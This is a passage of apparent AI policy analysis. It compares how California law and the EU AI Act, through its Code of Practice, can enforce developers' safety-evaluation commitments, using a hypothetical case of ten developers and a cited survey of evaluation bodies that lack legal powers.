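Ease of enforcement is not evidence that a duty protects anyone, because a law that required nothing would also need no experts to enforce it. In the hypothetical case, California needs no biologist to conclude that the developer complied, because the developer made no promise that poor testing could break. CSIS finds that the heavier state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Duties that companies already perform are easy to check, but they change company behaviour less.

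Suppose ten developers release models after tests as weak as this one, and three of them had promised something better. California can act against those three, and good lawyers may be enough to catch them all. If all ten have signed the Code, the AI Office can pursue the same three for failing to follow their frameworks, and may also pursue the other seven for poor evaluations. Without evaluators, it would catch at most three. With enough expertise to prove two more cases, it would catch five. The EU law relies more on expertise because of these extra cases, which the state law does not cover.

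The calculation assumes that both regulators find the three broken promises equally easily, which may not be true. California's frameworks are public, so anyone can compare them with a developer's conduct, whereas the detailed European versions go only to the AI Office. A small office with many confidential reports could miss a contradiction that an outside reader would have spotted in a public one. The result also changes if developers respond to the state laws by promising less. If none of the ten had promised anything specific, even skilled lawyers in California would find no breaches.

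Expertise without legal powers also has limits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. It found that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find. A body without legal powers might well be able to produce the score of 35, but it could not make the developer add safeguards.
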